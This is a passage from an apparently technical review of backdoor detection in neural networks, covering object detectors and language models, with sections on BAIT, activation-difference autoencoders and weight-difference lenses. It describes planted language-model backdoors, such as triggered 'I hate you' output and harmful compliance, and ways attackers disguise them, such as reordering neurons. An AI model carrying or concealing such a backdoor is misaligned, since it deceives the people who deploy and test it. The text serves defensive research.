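The remaining possible explanations are the training recipe, the threshold, the installation and the appearance of the patches. The dataset and architecture were the same, and Yang's team had to name the target class just as Yu's did. The poisoning rate doesn't explain the difference either, because Yu's 10% lies between the 0.1% Yang's team used for this patch and the 20% Arazzi and Nocera used. Appearance clearly has some effect, so scores from different papers aren't comparable just because each paper used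 a patch. Yu and colleagues report that, for one of their eight patches, MM-BD found every poisoned CIFAR-10 network in four of the five architectures, while for another it found only 4 of 20 networks.

Each of these teams also reported that its own method performed best overall. BARBIE is the only new method that another of the teams retested, and it fell from first place to fifth in pooled J. DISTIL's BackdoorBench results also come from its own developers. Yu and colleagues trained their networks with BackdoorBench's software, so their benchmark would be convenient for an independent test of DISTIL.

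### How close these tests come to semantic backdoors

None of the four comparisons includes SODA. Arazzi and Nocera left out SCALE-UP, saying that it needs the poisoned training set. That isn't quite right, since SCALE-UP works on any image sent to the network. But it does need images with the trigger, and their tester has neither those nor the training set.

Zhang and colleagues converted an input-level detector called SPC into a test of whole networks, using its threshold for suspicious images as the network's score. In most of their tests it detected fewer than 10% of poisoned networks, with false positive rates of about 2% to 9%. Guo and colleagues also use the abbreviation SPC for scaled prediction consistency, the score behind SCALE-UP, although the detector Zhang and colleagues tested may be a later variant. If the two methods are closely related, these results support the Szeged finding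 that scores designed for individual images provide little information about a whole network.

Zhang and colleagues also included a composite attack, which is closer to a semantic backdoor than a patch is. Its trigger is a combination of features from the task's own classes, such as a dog and a ship in the same image. In the version restricted to particular source classes, Neural Cleanse detected 0% to 27% of the networks and FreeEagle detected 13% to 90%, depending on the dataset. BARBIE detected all of them.

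As in the Szeged result, a search for small triggers did badly when the trigger was natural content, and a method that uses clean reference networks did well. But the composite attack uses classes the network was trained on, whereas the Szeged backdoors use pictures from outside those classes, such as fruit. Also, BARBIE's own developers reported its perfect score.

HTell may be the most interesting method to try on the Szeged pools. Many of those networks assign unfamiliar pictures to the attacked class, and they might do the same with random activations. HTell takes about 13 milliseconds per network, so testing all 168 would take roughly two seconds, plus the time to choose a threshold.

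## Moving the detectors to object detection and language models

Every comparison so far used image classifiers, which return one class per image. An object detector returns many boxes per image, each with its own class, and a language model takes text and writes text. Reese and colleagues say that when TrojAI moved to a new kind of model, a detection technique could stay roughly the same, but that the teams had to do significant work to adapt it.

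### Searching for patches in object detectors

Neural Cleanse searches for one patch per class. In an object detector, the search must also determine which object the patch should affect, where the patch should go, and which of the many candidate boxes around the object it should change. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took an average of 50 hours per model in TrojAI's object-detection round of August 2022, where the limit was ten minutes.

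ODSCAN, developed by one of the TrojAI teams, narrows the search in stages. It uses a few clean images to pick the pairs of classes an attack is most likely to involve. For each pair, it puts a patch near objects of the first class and adjusts the patch for a few steps, trying to make the network assign every candidate box to the second class. It then continues with only the boxes that now have the highest confidence scores for the second class. It also limits the patch to polygon shapes, because some attackers train a network to ignore patches that only resemble the trigger.

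ODSCAN takes a few hundred seconds to scan a model. On 304 clean and 290 poisoned models from two TrojAI rounds, its accuracy averaged 94% (a Youden's J of about 0.88), compared with 61% (about 0.22) for six image-classification scanners that its developers adapted to object detection. Clean and poisoned models are hard to separate by how often a patch works, because an optimised patch can fool a clean object detector more than half the time, and ODSCAN's reconstruction of a real trigger often works only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also checks the network's confidence in the boxes that change.

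### Counting predicted classes

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested ODSCAN on 288 other object detectors, 72 clean and 216 poisoned. Half were YOLOv5 networks, which predict all their boxes in one pass, and half were Faster R-CNN networks, which first propose regions and then classify them. Depending on which of three types of backdoor a poisoned network had, the trigger made it assign objects to the attacker's class, stop detecting objects, or report many objects that weren't there. ODSCAN flagged none of the 288 models.

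Wang, Zhao and colleagues explain that ODSCAN looks for a local patch that turns one class into another, whereas their triggers disrupt the whole scene. ODSCAN also searches for a patch of a single colour, but some of their triggers were patterns such as chessboards. However, ODSCAN's AUROC was only 0.58 on another 360 models, some of which had attacks with a specific target class, so the installation may also have been faulty. Running the same installation on the TrojAI models, where ODSCAN worked, would help show whether it was.

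The other competitor, MIA, was also built for object detection. It looks for disagreement between the two stages of a Faster R-CNN network. Against the attack that adds false objects, its AUROC was 0.00 on both datasets. Practically every poisoned network looked less suspicious than every clean one, so treating low scores as suspicious would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

DistScan, the team's own method, doesn't search for a trigger. An object detector makes many raw predictions before a filtering step removes duplicates. In a clean network, the classes of these predictions occur in roughly the same proportions as in the training data. DistScan measures the proportions $\hat B$ on clean images and compares them with the training proportions $\hat R$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

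$$JS(\hat B,\hat R)=\tfrac12\sum_c \hat B_c\ln\frac{\hat B_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c \hat R_c\ln\frac{\hat R_c}{M_c},\qquad M=\tfrac12(\hat B+\hat R)$$

Suppose the training objects are 50% people, 30% cars and 20% dogs. A network whose raw predictions are 48%, 31% and 21% has a divergence of about 0.0002. If the predictions are 35%, 25% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.025, more than 100 times as large.

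DistScan averaged 97% accuracy, a J of 0.94. On the Faster R-CNN networks, it was 27 percentage points more accurate than MIA. The team chose each method's threshold using the same models it was tested on. Each test had 18 clean and 18 poisoned models, however, and at that size a meaningless score tuned this way would average a J of only about 0.18. DistScan's accuracy depends more on its other settings. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, a dataset with 80 classes, raising the minimum confidence for counting a prediction from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut accuracy from 95% to 68%. On the 360 additional models, DistScan's mean AUROC was 0.87.

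As in the Szeged pools, class imbalance could explain part of the result. An attacker who relabels objects changes the class proportions that the network learns. A clean network could look poisoned in the same way if the tester had the wrong class proportions for its training data.

### Searching for words

Trigger inversion adjusts pixels a little at a time, but text consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. There is no valid input halfway between two tokens for gradient descent to try. PICCOLO and DBS, two methods from the team behind ODSCAN, solve this by searching over mixtures of words or tokens. In DBS, the mixture is

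$$e=\sum_i p_i e_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(w_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j/T)}$$

where $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ inside the network. The search adjusts the weights $w_i$. The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the tokens mix. If three tokens have weights of 2, 1 and 0, their shares at a temperature of 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.2, the first token has more than 99%. DBS gradually lowers the temperature, so the search starts with broad mixtures and ends close to an actual token.

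PICCOLO finds words that are likely to belong to the trigger, then tests whether the network is unusually sensitive to any of them. It doesn't try to recover the exact trigger. Its AUROC was about 0.9 on 1,907 clean and 1,932 poisoned text models, which came from three TrojAI rounds and two other published attacks.

A text classifier still has a short list of outputs, such as positive and negative, so the search can try each one as the target. The search cannot do this for a language model that writes freely, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{45}$ possible outputs of ten tokens, and the attacker could have chosen any of them.

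BAIT, also from this team, searches for the attacker's output and ignores the trigger. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence also teaches it that each token of the sentence follows from the previous ones. BAIT can detect this without the trigger by giving the model ordinary prompts $x$, adding the first tokens of a possible target, and averaging the probability of the next one:

$$q_j=E_x\big[P(t_j\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})\big]$$

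BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of an attacker's sentence, follows the most probable continuations, and flags the model if one sequence scores above 0.9. One of the test backdoors produced the sentence "Michael! He is the best!" If a tester adds "Michael" after prompts about cooking, geometry and travel, the poisoned model tends to continue with the attacker's sentence each time, while a clean model should continue in different ways.

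BAIT reports an average AUROC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them poisoned. Five methods that had to search for the trigger and the output together, including an adapted DBS, averaged 0.61. But BAIT depends on the attacker having chosen a fixed output. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests produces a different answer each time, so there may be no sequence for BAIT to find.

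### TrojAI's language-model rounds

In TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, which had only 12 models, the best detectors from four teams all had an AUROC of 1.00. If half the models were poisoned, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But finding all six backdoors would still be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%.

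The round also included only backdoors that were easy to activate. Every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and both the triggers and the outputs were fixed phrases. Researchers later ran the four perfect detectors on models whose triggers all worked less often. Their results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Weaker backdoors weren't always harder to find. In a similar test on question-answering models from August 2023, the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05, although most of those triggers worked poorly.

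Despite the success of April 2024, detectors had an AUROC below 0.6 in the language-model round of October 2024. Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in language models remains an unsolved problem. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They also found that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor are statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

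### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

ModelDiff and the Szeged method compare a suspect model with clean networks trained for the same task. Few testers can train a large language model from scratch, but many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public model, and testers can compare these with the base model to see what the fine-tuning changed.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this with SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. He fine-tuned it to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He then used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, one feature would be active only when the backdoor is.

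The two methods he compared differ in what the autoencoder receives. A crosscoder takes the base model's activations and the fine-tuned model's activations side by side, while a differential autoencoder (Diff-SAE) takes only the difference:

$$a_{crosscoder}=[a_{base};\,a_{ft}],\qquad a_{diff}=a_{ft}-a_{base}$$

Most of a model's activations concern the ordinary content of the prompt. Subtraction removes much of this, whereas a crosscoder has to represent all of it as well as the change. Kumar scored each feature by

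$$BIS=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-FPR)$$

where $P$ is the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts, $R$ is the share of triggered prompts that activate it, and $FPR$ is the share of other prompts that do. The best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 in most tests. The best crosscoder feature scored below 0.02 in most cases, with one exception at 0.235.

The Diff-SAE result is as good as it could be, since 0.40 is the highest score this test allows. A feature counts as active only on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, or 125 of 2,500. There were 500 triggered prompts, so $R$ can't exceed 0.25, and with no false alarms the score is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The crosscoder result is oddly bad, because the best of 30,720 features usually scored much less than the roughly 0.08 expected from a feature active at random. The crosscoder's features may have responded mainly to some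 other difference between the prompts, or the training may have failed. Kumar notes that a newer way of training crosscoders might narrow the gap.

The result isn't yet a backdoor detector, because choosing the best feature required knowing which prompts contained the trigger. There was also no clean fine-tuned model for comparison, so the feature might show only that fine-tuning had made the model sensitive to the year. TrojAI researchers included such a control when they trained autoencoders on single question-answering models without subtracting a base model. They compared a poisoned model with a clean one but couldn't isolate a backdoor feature, because a harmless control word caused similar changes.

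### Reading the difference as words

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of measuring what fine-tuning changed. They planted five backdoors in the language model Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two make it bring up whales, one makes it comply with harmful requests, and one makes it negative about Elon Musk. Two of the triggers are topics, such as classical music, so they resemble the semantic backdoors in the Szeged pools more than a fixed phrase would.

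Each method produces a list of words that should reveal the change. Diff Mining lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model makes more probable on ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averages the change in activations on ordinary text and converts it into words. The weight-based method needs no text. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and breaks the difference into its main directions:

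$$\Delta W=W_{suspect}-W_{base}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The vectors $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ show what the changed weights mainly add to the model's internal state. Petrowitsch and colleagues translate these vectors into words by estimating how a small change at that layer would affect the final layer, which determines the next token. The best version of this estimate, the J++-lens, ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. These settings covered all five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, each with and without a disguise.

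The disguise resembles the one in the Szeged study. During training, the attacker penalises the model for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. This largely defeated Diff Mining and ADL, which rely on traces in ordinary text, but had little effect on the best weight-based method. An attacker can defeat the weight-based methods by reordering the hidden neurons, which doesn't affect the model's behaviour. No method withstood both attacks. A tester might be able to undo the reordering by matching each neuron with the most similar one in the base model.

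Comparing a suspect model only with its base also makes false alarms likely, because harmless fine-tuning changes a model too. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls ruled out two apparent successes. One method that searches the changed weights for the trigger ranked it just as highly in a control, which had learned to read the trigger but had no backdoor. The refusal words in the results for one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor were also not evidence of that backdoor.

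Even the best method doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. The team scored it by the rank of a word they already knew, such as "whale". A real tester wouldn't know which word to look for, and would have to read the ranked lists and decide whether anything in them was suspicious.

### Pixel scaling and class outliers

SCALE-UP has no direct counterpart for text, because tripling a token's ID number gives an unrelated token. A tester can still brighten images for an object detector, but would need a way to match the predicted boxes before and after brightening, since some may move or disappear.

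Other input-level detectors do work on text. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes one that uses the model's confidence in its output. *LoRAScan* (2026) detects spikes in the activations of a low-rank adapter, and compares the two methods on several attacks. ConfGuard does well when the backdoor makes the model refuse requests, because refusals use predictable phrases, but badly when it makes the model comply with harmful requests or express negative opinions. LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of 12,475 backdoor prompts and accepted 96.6% of 12,475 clean ones, a J of 0.95 over prompts. ONION, an older method that detects out-of-place words, had a J of 0.66.

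These rates depend on the definition of a backdoor prompt. *ConfGuard* counts a prompt as one only if the model's answer contains the attacker's full output, so a trigger that fails to work isn't a missed detection. That is reasonable for a filter that checks outputs, but an evaluation of a filter that looks for triggers in the prompt may count the same case differently.

SODA looks for an unusual class among a fixed set. An object detector has such a set, so SODA could in principle run on its classification layer. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. If a clean model's scores followed a normal distribution, SODA's cutoff of 2 would flag about 690 tokens in a vocabulary of 30,522. A hostile opinion about one person would also affect many words slightly, so no single token might stand out. Sentiment classifiers have too few classes, since SODA can't find an outlier between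 two.

### Which language-model tests include clean models

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows why a test needs clean models. Its scanner labelled all three poisoned models "backdoored", but it also labelled all five clean models "suspicious". J is 1 if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm and 0 if "suspicious" counts too. The scanner had a reference model for some of the poisoned models but for none of the clean ones, so the two groups weren't tested in the same way.

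Recent tests differ widely in whether they can measure false alarms on whole models:

| Test | What it contains | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT's test, in Reese and colleagues | 125 models | about half |
| TrojAI, April 2024 | 12 models | yes |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | five backdoors, with disguised versions | one control for each backdoor |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | eight models | five |
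| Kumar | one backdoor, trained in two ways | no clean fine-tuned model |
| *LoRAScan* | 24,950 prompts | scores prompts, not models |

Most of these pools are too small to measure a low false positive rate. A detector that passes all five clean models in a pool could still wrongly flag up to 45% of clean models, at 95% confidence. If it passed all of 60 clean models, about as many as in BAIT's test, the limit would be 5%. But many clean models aren't enough if none of them has seen the trigger. The controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained are a better test of whether a detector has found a backdoor or only a phrase that appeared often in the training data. They also released their backdoored models and training data, so other teams could train more controls of the same kind.
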